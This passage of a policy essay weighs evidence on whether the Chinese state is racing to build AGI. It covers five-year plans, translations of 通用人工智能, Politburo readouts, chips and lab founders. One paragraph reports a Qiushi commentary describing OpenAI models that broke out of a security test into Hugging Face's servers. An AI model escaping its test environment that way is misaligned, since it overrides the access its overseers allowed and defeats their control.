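The other part is about who in America benefits from talk of a race with China. An article in Transformer, which draws on a forthcoming paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives many examples. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill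 requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centers.

However, a claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to make it. Whether Altman was right in 2017 depends on whether China had such a program, not on whether OpenAI wanted money. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. Advocates' interests also differ. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite competition with China but draw opposite conclusions about chip exports.

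Motive still affects how strongly an assertion counts as evidence. If a company would warn of a Chinese race whether or not one existed, its warning is not evidence of one. The same caution applies to Chinese statements, because officials have reason to play down their ambitions to foreign audiences and founders have reason to play theirs up to investors. Qian notes that Zhipu's chief executive described his path to AGI shortly before the company went public.

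So Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion has to rest on the evidence about China. It holds up well against the claim that China has a central crash program, but less well against the claim that Chinese companies want AGI. Transformer concedes that several of them do, but objects that they invest far less than American labs. Tang's promise to match Mythos also makes it hard to maintain that only American companies are in the race.

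## What China's planning documents say about AGI

The Chinese state publishes a great deal about what it wants from AI, and people who disagree about whether Beijing is racing toward AGI often quote the same few lines. What those lines prove depends on the official standing of their source documents and on the translation of the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*).

### How Chinese policy documents rank

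Five-year plans are among China's most authoritative planning documents. In the preamble to the current plan, available in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government says the plan sets out "the strategic intentions of the state" and the government's priorities. Such plans shape budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. But they can be imprecise. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of experts' comments on the new plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says five-year plans are now high-level guidance. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at a Georgetown University research center, calls this one long on aspirations and short on specifics.

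Plans and "opinions" from the State Council cover a single field in more detail. They are policy rather than law, but officials still have to act on them. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) classifies the 2017 AI plan as policy. In the cover notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council tells every provincial government and ministry to implement the plan carefully.

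The Politburo outranks the State Council but publishes much less. It makes decisions and reviews the economy at its regular meetings, and it holds study sessions where experts lecture and Xi Jinping gives a speech. The state news agency then publishes a summary, called a readout. Officials watch readouts closely for new phrases, but a new phrase usually comes with no budget and no office responsible for acting on it.

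Ministries turn general wording into nearer-term targets. After the 2017 plan, for example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote a three-year action plan focused on AI in manufacturing (DigiChina, *Translation*). Cities and provinces can offer companies money and computing power, but their measures apply only locally. Because they compete with one another for industry, they also have a reason to attach a fashionable national label to projects they already wanted.

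The authority of an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, depends on who wrote it. In 2026 the journal published *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), a speech Xi had given to the Politburo. It also published an article by Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state think tank, and a commentary by Wen Ping (2026), a pen name. Xi's speech is an instruction, while the other two are better evidence of what people are allowed to argue in public than of what the leadership has decided. Such articles can still matter, because ideas also reach the leadership from below. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi's pronouncements, and that a wider group of scientists and advisers helps shape it.

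### One term with two translations

*Tongyong* means general or general-purpose, as opposed to *zhuanyong*, special-purpose. *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, so *tongyong rengong zhineng* means "general AI". In the English term AGI, "general" describes the intelligence and usually implies a comparison with the human mind, whereas *tongyong* describes the AI and may mean only that one system can do many jobs. That meaning would already include ChatGPT, but not a program that only recognizes faces.

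But Chinese writers also use the term for AGI in the full sense. In July 2026 Zhong Yan, writing on *Qiushi*'s website, reported Elon Musk's view that AI might escape human control and threaten human survival once someone achieves 通用人工智能, which can hardly refer to today's chatbots. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, mentioned the term alongside superintelligence in an interview with the AI scientist Zeng Yi. China Daily's English version of the interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence". In a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026), the introduction lists 通用人工智能 as a topic, and the essay on that topic has "AGI" in its title, in Latin letters.

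Specialists disagree about how to translate a phrase in the new Five-Year Plan. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo translates it as "artificial general intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose" AI and contrasts it with American definitions based on human-like intelligence. Costigan's translation cannot be right for every text, given how Party media use the term.

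Context often shows which meaning is intended. If a writer contrasts the term with AI for particular industries, it probably means general-purpose AI. If the subject is superintelligence or human survival, it means AGI. Verbs also help, because people "achieve" or "explore" what does not yet exist and "apply" what does. A research program on human cognition suggests AGI, while a prize for business software suggests general-purpose AI.

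If central leaders meant AGI, they have been interested in building it since at least 2023, which would support part of the claim that Beijing is trying to get it. If they meant general-purpose AI, they may only have wanted a Chinese ChatGPT. Neither reading is enough to show that China has a crash program to build AGI.

Chinese readers of American documents now face the same problem. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An analyst in Beijing who took the term literally could read an agency's document about an office chatbot as describing a superintelligence program.

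### The 2017 plan and the first mention

The New Generation AI Development Plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's numerical targets are for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. None of the goals requires a machine with human-level abilities. The plan also leaves the choice of technical route largely to companies, under a principle translated as "market-dominant".

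The six characters 通用人工智能 appear in a box listing eight areas of basic theory. They are at the end of the first item, on big data, in the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation translates the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and takes it as an early sign that the state was aiming for AGI. DigiChina translates it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Chinese grammar allows either reading, because *tongyong* ("general" or "common") can describe the intelligence or the models. If it describes the models, the phrase is about mathematics that works across many kinds of AI.

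The second reading fits the box better. The box's other items are similarly technical, and the one on swarm intelligence (large groups of people or machines solving problems together) also ends with "common" computing models. A national goal of building AGI would be an odd last entry in a list about data.

Other passages in the plan are more ambitious. The State Council wanted research on combined human-machine systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also wanted machines that perceive better than humans, computing modeled on the brain, and AI that generalizes well. These passages show that officials were willing to support research that might lead to AGI. But they appear among dozens of other topics, including virtual reality and self-driving ships, and the plan doesn't give AGI priority over them.

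The 2017 plan is the earliest of the main national texts to contain the term 通用人工智能, but probably not in the sense of AGI. Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name, although he has already quoted it from the 2017 plan. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post about the 2026 plan, correctly traces the characters to 2017 but favors "general-purpose" as the translation. The Politburo's April 2023 readout was the first of the main national texts to treat 通用人工智能 as something to develop in its own right, and the March 2026 plan was the first five-year plan to do so.

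### The Politburo in 2018 and 2023

In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He called AI a strategic lever for winning the global contest in science and urged researchers to venture into its "uncharted zones" and make breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. The speech is good evidence that he wanted China to lead in AI and to depend less on foreign technology. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) but argues that the speech presupposed an ambition to build it. That reads too much into the speech, because a leader who wanted original research in any important field might talk the same way, and Xi's stated aims included upgrading industry.

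The Politburo used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the readout of a regular meeting on the economy, the leaders called for attention to developing it, a good environment for innovation and precautions against risks. The term took up part of one sentence in a long survey of economic policy. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* mistakenly describes the meeting as a study session, which would imply that the Politburo had met specifically to consider AI.

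It is unclear from the readout what the leaders meant. The date and the economic setting suggest the technology behind ChatGPT, which Chinese companies were then hurrying to copy. But ChatGPT had also started people talking about AGI worldwide, and the drafters may not have distinguished between the two. They gave no ministry a task and set no date. The sentence shows at most that top leaders had noticed the new models and wanted China to have them.

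### What Beijing and other cities adopted

Local governments went into more detail. In May 2023, within weeks of the Politburo meeting, the city of Beijing issued measures with 通用人工智能 in their title. According to Johnson, officials planned to pool computing power, build open datasets for training models, fund research on algorithms and set up platforms for testing general AI. They also wanted to explore robots and computing modeled on the brain as new paths to AGI.

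The document uses the term in both senses. Its search for new paths through brain-like systems makes sense only if the goal lies beyond existing models. But the city also wanted to apply general AI in medicine, finance, government and self-driving cars, and there the term must mean technology that already existed. The measures therefore support AGI research as part of a larger program to make Beijing a center of the AI industry.

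The city of Beijing's interest in AGI predates ChatGPT. In 2020 it backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is tasked with building "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Few official Chinese projects have a goal closer to what English speakers mean by AGI. Two national ministries also back the institute, so support for AGI research is not purely local. But such an institute is more like publicly funded research in other countries than a program with authority over China's companies.

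Elsewhere the term 通用人工智能 ("general AI") often covers ordinary industrial policy. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia, which wants to fill its data centers, held a contest in "general AI" applications that attracted more than 120 enterprises, and opened a center for integrating general AI with industry. The term almost certainly means general-purpose AI here. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a notice inviting research in five branches of the field: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. That is closer to a research agenda for AGI, but the breadth of the list suggests that the city was pursuing several approaches rather than committing to one. Counting the Chinese programs with 通用人工智能 in their names would therefore greatly exaggerate the effort going into human-level AI.

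### The April 2025 session and "AI Plus"

Xi's second Politburo study session on AI came three months after DeepSeek released R1. He said China should seize the opportunity and gain the advantage in AI, and called for progress in basic theory and for a system of chips and software under Chinese control. He also wanted companies to lead in joining AI research to industry.

Johnson interprets this as a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable goal, but almost any ambitious speech about AI could be read that way. The Politburo had used the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) two years earlier, and it had more reason to use it again after R1. The term's absence from the readout is mild evidence that Xi did not want to make AGI a national slogan. He may still have been interested in it, since progress in theory and control over chips would help with AGI too.

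The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions followed in August. Johnson argues that they confirmed AGI as a leadership goal, but the passages he quotes concern AI agents, smart devices, models for scientific research, companies built around AI and models delivered as a service. The main numerical targets are for adoption, with new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". Officials could meet all of these targets without anyone building AGI, and building it would not necessarily help them meet the 2027 target.

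At a June 2025 meeting, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to coordinate work on 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and 行业专用大模型 (large models for particular industries). The contrast with *zhuanyong* ("specialized") shows that *tongyong* means "general-purpose" here. Johnson correctly translates the first phrase as "general large models", yet concludes from the meeting that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. A factory that uses a general model to write maintenance reports is carrying out this policy without working on AGI.

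Johnson also makes an argument that does not depend on the word. He thinks the Party sees frontier research and wide use as mutually reinforcing, so a plan full of applications can still serve an AGI strategy. The text of "AI Plus" is compatible with this claim about Beijing's overall priorities but does not establish it.

### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan contains the clearest reference to AGI in any major national document. A sentence encouraging innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents, robots and swarm intelligence, also includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, roughly "explore development paths for general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* identifies this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo mentioned it in 2023, which is consistent with its absence from the "AI Plus" opinions.

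"AGI" is probably the better translation here. The plan separately calls for developing general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries, so the drafters already had a term for systems like ChatGPT. When they also called for exploring paths for 通用人工智能, they presumably meant something further off. Costigan translates the term as general-purpose AI but infers from the word "pathways" that it is a goal for several years ahead. That inference is hard to reconcile with the translation, because general-purpose models were in wide use by 2026.

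Even if the plan does mean AGI, it commits to little. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The newsletter on AI safety puts the new plan's total at 30. On either count AI has become much more prominent, but AGI gets only half a sentence. None of the plan's 62 chapter titles mentions AI or AGI. "Explore" is also a cautious verb, as the newsletter notes, because it implies neither a date nor confidence in any one technical approach.

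The plan gives other technologies much more support than AGI. Triolo points out that it puts robotics and embodied AI in the same tier as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. It supports these "future industries" with large demonstration programs, testing bases and ways for the state to share investors' risks. The leadership could have offered AGI researchers similar support in the same document if it had wanted to make AGI a national mission.

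Premier Li Qiang's annual government work report, delivered at the same session of the legislature, did not mention AGI. It called for faster adoption of AI agents and support for open-source developers. Costigan concludes that AGI belongs in the five-year plan but is not pressing enough for the one-year plan. This is a fair reading, though the work report is short and leaves out a lot. A ministry plan for AGI with its own targets, like the one for manufacturing that followed the 2017 plan, would be much stronger evidence of commitment than another mention of AGI.

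### What public documents cannot show

Mao's government did not publish its 1955 decision to build an atomic bomb, and a secret AGI program would not appear in a five-year plan either. The absence of any mention in the public record is therefore weak evidence against a small secret program, but stronger evidence against a very large one, which would need chips and researchers from companies that outsiders watch closely.

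The documents also don't show what individual leaders believe. Many offices contribute to a national plan, and a half-sentence on AGI might reflect Xi's own interest or a request from the science ministry. It might also be a compromise, made easier by the term's vagueness, between people who meant different things by it.

China could also do more than its cautious wording suggests. In the DigiChina forum, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace observes that China tends to promise too little in its clean energy plans. It added about 950 gigawatts of solar power during the previous plan, far more than people had thought possible. If AGI began to look profitable or militarily urgent, the labs and the state could move just as far beyond "exploring". Bold wording can also hide a failure. Murphy notes that the new plan gives much more space than the last one to putting companies at the center of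 innovation, which he takes as a sign that the earlier effort had not worked.

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

Party publications paid more attention to the dangers of advanced AI as 2026 went on. As late as June, Yang Jianlei (2026), writing in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, described AI as a new tool of production and dismissed the idea that people really want to create another kind of "mind". In July, according to ChinaTalk, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. A week later, Zhong Yan's commentary discussed OpenAI models that had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It treated loss of control as a real risk and used the incident to criticize American regulation as too lax.

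On November 16, *Qiushi* itself went further, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people expect of it, and that such AI might endanger humanity's survival, according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said no Chinese outlet of comparable authority had used stronger words about existential risk.

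The translation is also uncertain. In English, "intelligence explosion" is an established name for runaway recursive self-improvement. Some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s phrase, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. *Baofa* is the word for a volcanic eruption or an outbreak of disease, while the usual word for an explosion is *baozha*. The warning about human survival makes the stronger sense plausible, but the phrase alone does not prove that the passage refers to self-improving AI.

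Some readers also think the article expresses the journal's own view and does not mark a change in policy. Even so, it is evidence that people close to the leadership have considered what very powerful AI might do. It is much weaker evidence that they are trying to build it, since a government that expected an intelligence explosion might hurry to get there first or might seek an agreement with its rival. *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down. On November 20, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

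## Whether Beijing puts applications ahead of AGI

China's planning documents contain far more about robots and factory software than about AGI. Some analysts infer that the leadership wants AI as an industrial tool and has little interest in AGI. Others think it wants both and expects each to help the other.

### The applications-first reading

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, has stated this view most directly. He testified to a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to improve manufacturing, health care, science and public services (Chan 2026). He thinks China is competing instead to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and build them into physical products such as cars and robots.

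Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had made a similar argument the previous summer. Schmidt and Xu (2025), in *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, wrote that China is "far less concerned" than America with AI that surpasses humans. They pointed to AI in the WeChat app, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances, and to village contests in which farmers helped improve AI tools for the harvest. These examples show that Chinese companies put AI to use quickly, but they are weaker evidence of what the leadership wants, because it is possible to spread today's AI and work on AGI at the same time, as Google does.

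The view therefore depends more on government targets, government money and leaders' beliefs. The best-known targets are the 70 and 90 percent adoption rates in "AI Plus". Arcesati's article for the Berlin research institute MERICS, *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats these numbers as largely non-binding signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Officials do at least describe progress in terms of adoption. In August 2026 a vice minister of industry told reporters that companies had largely integrated AI into every stage of production, from research and design to maintenance, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026).

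Funding is harder to interpret. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) calls the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Chen argues that the state funds industrial automation ahead of cutting-edge research, which forces AI companies to keep costs down and look for revenue. One reason for the caution is concern about jobs. AI could automate much of the work that new graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics do, and 42 percent of Chinese undergraduates study those fields.

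But some of the largest sums go to chips, which can run a factory's quality-control software or train a frontier model. Arcesati cites a report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for chip companies. Chan himself calls the effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". So China may already have a crash program for something AGI would need, though not for AGI itself. Chan traces the program's urgency to American restrictions on Huawei and on chip exports, and those would be reason enough for it even if Beijing had no interest in AGI.

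*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) compares "AI Plus" with the 2015 "Internet Plus" policy, which encouraged existing industries to go online. Nobody "won" the internet, Chan writes, and Beijing seems to see AI the same way, as a technology that rewards whoever uses it best over the long run. Arcesati also expects policy to favor wide use, but she thinks the leadership regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and expects it to help with problems ranging from an aging population to climate change. If she is right, the comparison with the internet understates how much Beijing expects from AI. But Beijing could have great faith in AI as a cure for domestic problems without wanting AGI.

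Chan also thinks Beijing is not preoccupied with AGI partly because many people in China expect to catch up quickly if America gets there first. At a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works. But a government that expected to copy AGI within months might want it badly and still see no point in racing for it. Its lack of hurry would then be poor evidence about its long-term aims, though still good evidence that it isn't racing.

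### The case that Beijing wants both

In an October 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson argues that frontier research and wide use of AI are "mutually reinforcing" in Chinese policy. Wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, and research breakthroughs give China control over the underlying technology. The policy documents he relies on mostly do not show that AGI is the goal, so his case depends largely on how he connects them to other evidence.

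Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson takes this, together with DeepSeek's R1, as a sign that the state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. He assumes that big companies express the state's priorities. By that reasoning, though, remarks by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, would support the opposite conclusion. Qian reports Ren as saying that China focuses on using AI for practical problems, whereas America pursues AGI.

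Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a better argument in a reply to op-eds by Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center. They accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but argue that it has "by no means de-emphasized" state-sponsored work on AGI. Besides large language models, Chinese scientists are trying brain-inspired AI, systems that link human brains to computers, and embodied AI.

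The embodied route matters most here because, if it works, using AI would also be a way of doing AGI research. When a warehouse robot drops a box, its developers can train the next version on the record of that failure so that it handles boxes better. Some Chinese scientists believe that, with enough robots in enough places, this process could produce general intelligence that no amount of text would. If they are right, a policy of putting robots in every factory would also be an AGI policy, and Beijing would largely not have to choose between applications and AGI.

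Some of the scientists who hold such views have access to China's top leaders. Qian notes that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, thinks AGI must be able to handle physical surroundings and human society, not just process data. But leaders can listen to a scientist without adopting his goals. Qian also finds that state-backed labs interpret "AI Plus" creatively to justify AGI research, which suggests that the researchers want AGI more than their funders do. And if all work on warehouse robots counts as AGI research, no pattern of spending could be evidence against the claim that Beijing wants AGI.

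### Wuhan: from a city to a country

CSET's most detailed example is Wuhan, an industrial city of more than ten million people in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", whose immediate aim was to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 Peking University and its partners set up an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator".

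The simulator is a virtual society of millions of artificial people. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services, and its developers want officials to use it to try out policies, monitor the movement of people and get early warning of trouble. They had released version 1.0 by October 2024. Hannas and colleagues think the larger purpose is for the AI to learn from the society it helps manage, improve its performance and eventually become AGI.

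The study gives good evidence that the developers want AGI. The institute's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and considers embodiment a precondition for AGI. But the study reports no measurements showing that the system becomes more capable through use, and the project's computing power was modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center, which hosts the project's main language model, had 400 petaflops (400 quadrillion calculations a second) in September 2024. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The center also served about 300 companies. The city as a whole expected to have 75 times as much computing power in 2025, but spread across several networks. Embodied AI may need less computing power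 than language models, but nobody has shown that it can reach AGI with so little.

The claim about Beijing's intentions is weaker still. Hannas and colleagues expect the central government to extend the system to other cities if it succeeds, because China often tests national programs in one place first. They also quote a Wuhan institute's promise to serve "the whole country". China does test programs this way, but many pilots are never expanded, and a local institute has good reason to advertise itself as a national model. City officials would want a tool for watching crowds and predicting unrest whether or not it led to AGI.

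The study contains better evidence of a national aim, which has little to do with Wuhan. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, issued a guide for AGI research projects. Hannas and colleagues read one section as proof of state backing for the social simulator, but the passage they quote only calls for realistic simulated environments in which AI agents can act. Another section asks for research on "humanlike cognitive learning", which makes it likely that the foundation means AGI and not just general-purpose AI. A national agency therefore funds work toward AGI under that name, but governments fund many long-shot ideas through their science foundations, so how much this funding shows about priorities depends on the size of the grants.

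### What silence can show

Chan based much of his February 2026 argument on what Chinese policy left out. The 2017 plan mentioned AGI once in passing, and neither "AI Plus" nor Xi's 2025 speech on AI mentioned it. Less than three weeks after Chan made this argument, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) identified the new plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One phrase does not show that Beijing has made AGI a priority, but it does show that inferring a lack of interest from silence was risky. Chan's April statement that AGI is "not" the goal is therefore too strong. It would have been easier to defend the claim that AGI is a minor goal.

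Chan also argues that when official texts did use the Chinese term for AGI, they meant general-purpose AI. He cites a 2023 article in the *People's Daily* that explained the term after the Politburo used it. The article contrasts general AI with AI built for a single task. Its example is a system that combines text, images and speech to handle a new problem, which fits today's chatbots. But the article also equates general AI with "strong AI", a term that usually implies a human level of understanding, and says it generalizes the way a person does. The article is better evidence that its writers had not distinguished general-purpose AI from AGI than that they had rejected AGI.

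Chan doubts that Beijing is keeping quiet about AGI to hide its interest. China has public institutes with AGI in their names, and a government trying to conceal its interest would probably stop company founders from talking about AGI in interviews. This is evidence against a policy of total secrecy, but it doesn't rule out a secret project alongside the public ones, which might even provide cover for it.

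### Scarcity or preference

Chinese labs concentrate on efficient models partly because they are short of chips and capital, so their spending doesn't clearly show what they would prefer to build. Chan points out that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, describes the Chinese approach as driven partly by necessity and partly by policy.

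About a month after writing that China was far less concerned with AGI, Eric Schmidt warned that America could lose the AI race because China was applying AI so widely, and said that chip restrictions had slowed China's AGI ambitions, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025). If Schmidt is right about the chips, China did have AGI ambitions, and some of the Chinese pragmatism he admired was a response to American policy.

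When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing had something close to a free choice about whether to let Chinese companies buy it. Brookings notes that Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Arcesati sees a compromise, in which Chinese companies use some foreign chips for the most advanced work while Huawei and others catch up. The import limits are the best evidence that Beijing is not in a hurry, because Beijing gave up advanced chips it could have bought. But a government that expected AGI in 2040 might make the same choice, since it would want its own chips by then.

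The chip shortage may also have influenced what Chinese scientists believe about AGI. Qian suggests that researchers who cannot get enough chips have an incentive to favor theories of AGI in which robots and physical data matter more. She thinks these incentives developed alongside official priorities and sincere conviction. If she is right, a plentiful supply of chips could weaken the preference for embodied AI in Chinese policy.

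### Where the two sides agree

The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and his newsletter lists state-run institutes that work on it. CSET agrees with Schmidt that America's focus on large language models distracts companies from practical uses and other approaches. All of them think China spreads AI through its economy faster or more deliberately than the United States does. None of them describes a secret central program to build AGI, and Johnson, who makes the strongest claims about Beijing's ambitions, says the pursuit of AGI is not a "quixotic moonshot".

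Analysts differ over how much China's central leaders want AGI. Hannas and colleagues write that the two countries are racing to build it, but they document several lines of research with no deadline. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the evidence better than Chan's denial or Johnson's claim that AGI is a top priority. This curiosity supports the premise that parts of the Chinese state would like to have AGI, but not the urgency behind proposals for an American crash program, unless it could quickly turn into a Chinese crash effort.

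### How fast Beijing could change course

Schmidt and Xu (2025), in *China Tech Is Starting to Pull Ahead*, recall that when Schmidt and Henry Kissinger met China's top leaders in July 2023, the leaders did not seem to fully grasp the power of AI. The Politburo had called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* three months earlier, so this is another reason not to read much into the phrase. Nineteen months after the meeting, Xu found widespread optimism in China about DeepSeek and robots. The change was fast, but she describes the public mood, not government policy.

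Chips are a better precedent, and there Beijing's priorities changed much faster than China's manufacturing capability. American export controls in 2022 and 2023 turned a slow effort at self-sufficiency into a national priority. Yet in April 2026, Chan still described the capacity to manufacture advanced chips as China's main bottleneck, and he expected a commercial version of the country's most advanced lithography machine to take years.

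Beijing can also take control of companies and technology quickly. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that rules adopted on July 1, 2026 gave the government broad powers to unwind completed deals involving sensitive technology. Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. Officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including open-weight ones.

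Those talks bear on a test that Chan proposed in February. He said he would take notice if Beijing rushed to import chips, pooled the country's compute or moved from open models to closed ones. Beijing has not rushed to import chips. The national computing grid that officials presented in July is a decades-long project to make processing power a public utility, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). It would spread compute among many users, whereas an AGI program would concentrate it. There is some movement on openness, but its meaning is unclear. The Asia Society suggests that labs that reported no pressure may not have known about the talks, officials may disagree, or the planned limits may be narrow. Beijing may also have been responding in kind, since Washington had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models only weeks earlier.

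### What would carry over to an AGI program

Engineers would be the easiest resource to move to an AGI project. Researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot already train general models. Some researchers at Chinese companies have also worked at leading American labs. *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) describes Tencent's recruit from OpenAI as a sign that Chinese companies may be moving toward the American approach. Staff who adapt models for hospitals and factories would be less useful, because designing a large training run takes different skills. Merging rival teams would also take time.

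Chips used for applications would carry over only partly to building AGI. A chip used to answer customers' questions by day can help train a model at night, but a large training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them. China reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua, but a national total doesn't show how much of it could work on a single model. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, found that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware in other countries, through partners, where Beijing could not simply requisition it.

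The data's usefulness depends on which route leads to AGI. Graylin considers health data China's most underrated advantage and describes one company with free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year. Such records could produce excellent medical models but would do little to automate AI research, which depends on code and experiments. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* also says that much Chinese data is fragmented or too low in quality for training large models. Robot data would be more valuable if embodied AI is the right approach. But Graylin thinks software and training are holding Chinese robotics back, and he would judge its progress by these rather than by the number of robots sold.

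If AI that writes code and runs experiments leads to AGI within a few years, and Beijing is late to prioritize AGI, it would have good engineers but too few suitable chips in one place and a lot of data that is of little use for building AGI. If AGI instead comes from work on robots and factories, China could keep expanding its existing programs without a sudden switch. American officials watching for a change of policy might then see only more industrial spending.

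## What Chinese labs say they are building and whether they speak for the state

Chinese founders talk about AGI far more openly than Chinese officials do. Several call it their company's goal, and some now describe AI that will train its own successors. These statements are evidence that China is trying to build AGI only if the founders mean them and a company's goal reveals something about the country's.

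### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek

Liang was talking about AGI before DeepSeek released a model. In May 2023 the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves asked him why his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was going into large AI models. He answered that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023).

Liang gave the same outlet a longer interview in July 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said AGI might take two, five or ten years, but that people alive today would see it. He said a company that only wanted to sell applications could build on Llama, Meta's open model, as most Chinese companies did. Because DeepSeek was pursuing AGI, it redesigned the model's internal structure to get stronger models from limited resources. Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs, with one doubling due to weaker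 designs and training methods and another because their models learned less from the same data.

Liang had no investors to impress at the time, since High-Flyer paid for everything and he had no plans to raise money. But he did need researchers, and when the interviewer asked how such a quiet company could attract them, he said the best people want to work on the hardest problems. So the AGI goal is partly a recruiting pitch, though it would soon stop working if new hires were assigned to products like shopping assistants instead of AGI research.

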